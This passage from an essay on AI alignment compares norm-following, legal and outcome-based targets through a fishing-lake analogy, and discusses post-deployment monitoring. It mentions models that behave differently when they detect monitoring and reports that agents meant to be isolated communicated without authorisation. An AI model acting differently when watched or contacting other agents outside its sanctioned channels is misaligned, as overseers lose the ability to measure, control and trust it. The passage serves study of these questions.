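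The strongest reply to these objections is to measure compliance in actual use. If monitors keep running after deployment, the compliance rate comes from the behaviour the designer cares about, even if the model behaves differently when it detects monitoring, because the monitoring is present in use too. This works only for violations that can be tolerated once, since monitors find them after they happen. The designer no longer has to assume that tests resemble use, but does have to assume that future use will resemble past use.

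That assumption can fail for a group even when each agent stays the same, as when a sixth boat joins five others that have not changed. Conditions inside a test can also differ from what its designers intended. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another without authorisation. A compliance rate for isolated agents would have been a poor guide to that group's behaviour.

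### Whose goal counts

The discussion so far assumes that the goal is whatever the designer wants. If the owner of a trading bot writes its norms, perfect compliance may show that the bot serves its owner, even while other traders and savers lose money. Edelman and colleagues conclude that making individual systems serve their operators can't guarantee good results for society. There are at least three proposals for what to use instead of the operator's wishes.

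In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should be built to follow norms rather than to satisfy the combined preferences of everyone affected, which is the usual target. They object that preferences change, that people often can't rank their options, and that there is no agreed way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. They also think that no developer has an incentive to build a system that serves everyone impartially. In their view, an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant or a safe driver, and the affected parties should negotiate those standards.

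One example is a language model that can write stories copied from copyrighted works. Most users might say they would enjoy these stories, so a simple vote would allow them. A negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto.

On this view, being aligned means following the agreed norms, so there seems to be no gap between the norms and the goal. But people usually agree on a norm for a reason. Five fishers agree to catch 10 tonnes each because they want fish next year, and when the sixth arrives they would not accept perfect compliance as a success. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related point about preferences, warning against confusing a procedure for making decisions with the standard for judging the results. An agreed norm can also be such a procedure, and the parties then need some way to notice that it has stopped working and to renegotiate it.

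The parties may never agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that a system could follow the norms people would hypothetically agree to, and that each party can use its own system where the system's actions barely affect others. They accept that disagreement is dangerous when the effects on others are large, but expect people to agree on some norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. This seems right for a minimal safety rule, but parties dividing a scarce catch are likely to dispute what they would hypothetically agree to.

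Law offers norms that many people have already settled through public institutions. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that in a democracy this gives law a legitimacy that company policies lack. They propose that AI systems follow the rules that would apply to a human in the same position. For example, an agent advertising a product would not commit fraud, even if fraud law does not formally cover software. Law also has established methods for interpreting rules in new cases, which matters when a policy can be read in two ways.

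Someone still has to choose which law applies. If the lake lies on a border, the options include the law where the agent fishes, where its servers are, and where its developer, its user or the people affected live. Kolt and colleagues also describe legal compliance as a "lower bound", not a complete solution. Breaking the law probably means that an agent has failed in some way, but an agent may obey the law and still achieve very little. Edelman and colleagues point out that regulation takes years or decades to change, while the technology changes much faster.

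The remaining proposal is to skip the norms and judge the system by its outcomes, which the lake authority could do by counting the fish after every season. This avoids assuming that compliance achieves the goal, and it would have exposed the problem with the sixth agent after one season, when the stock stood at 80 tonnes. But the authority can't tell from the count who took too much, and a hard winter can lower the count even when every agent has behaved well. The authority needs records of compliance to distinguish overfishing from the effects of a hard winter.

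The choice of what to count can also go wrong. Edelman and colleagues describe how a person's wish for meaningful connection turns into "engagement" on a social media platform, then into daily active users for the company, and finally into quarterly revenue in the market. Each of these is an outcome, but each is further than the last from what the person wanted. At the lake, an authority might count the tonnes landed, since that is what the fishers sell. Over three seasons, six agents on the fixed quota land 160 tonnes, 10 more than they would have under the adaptive quota, but they leave no fish for the fourth season.
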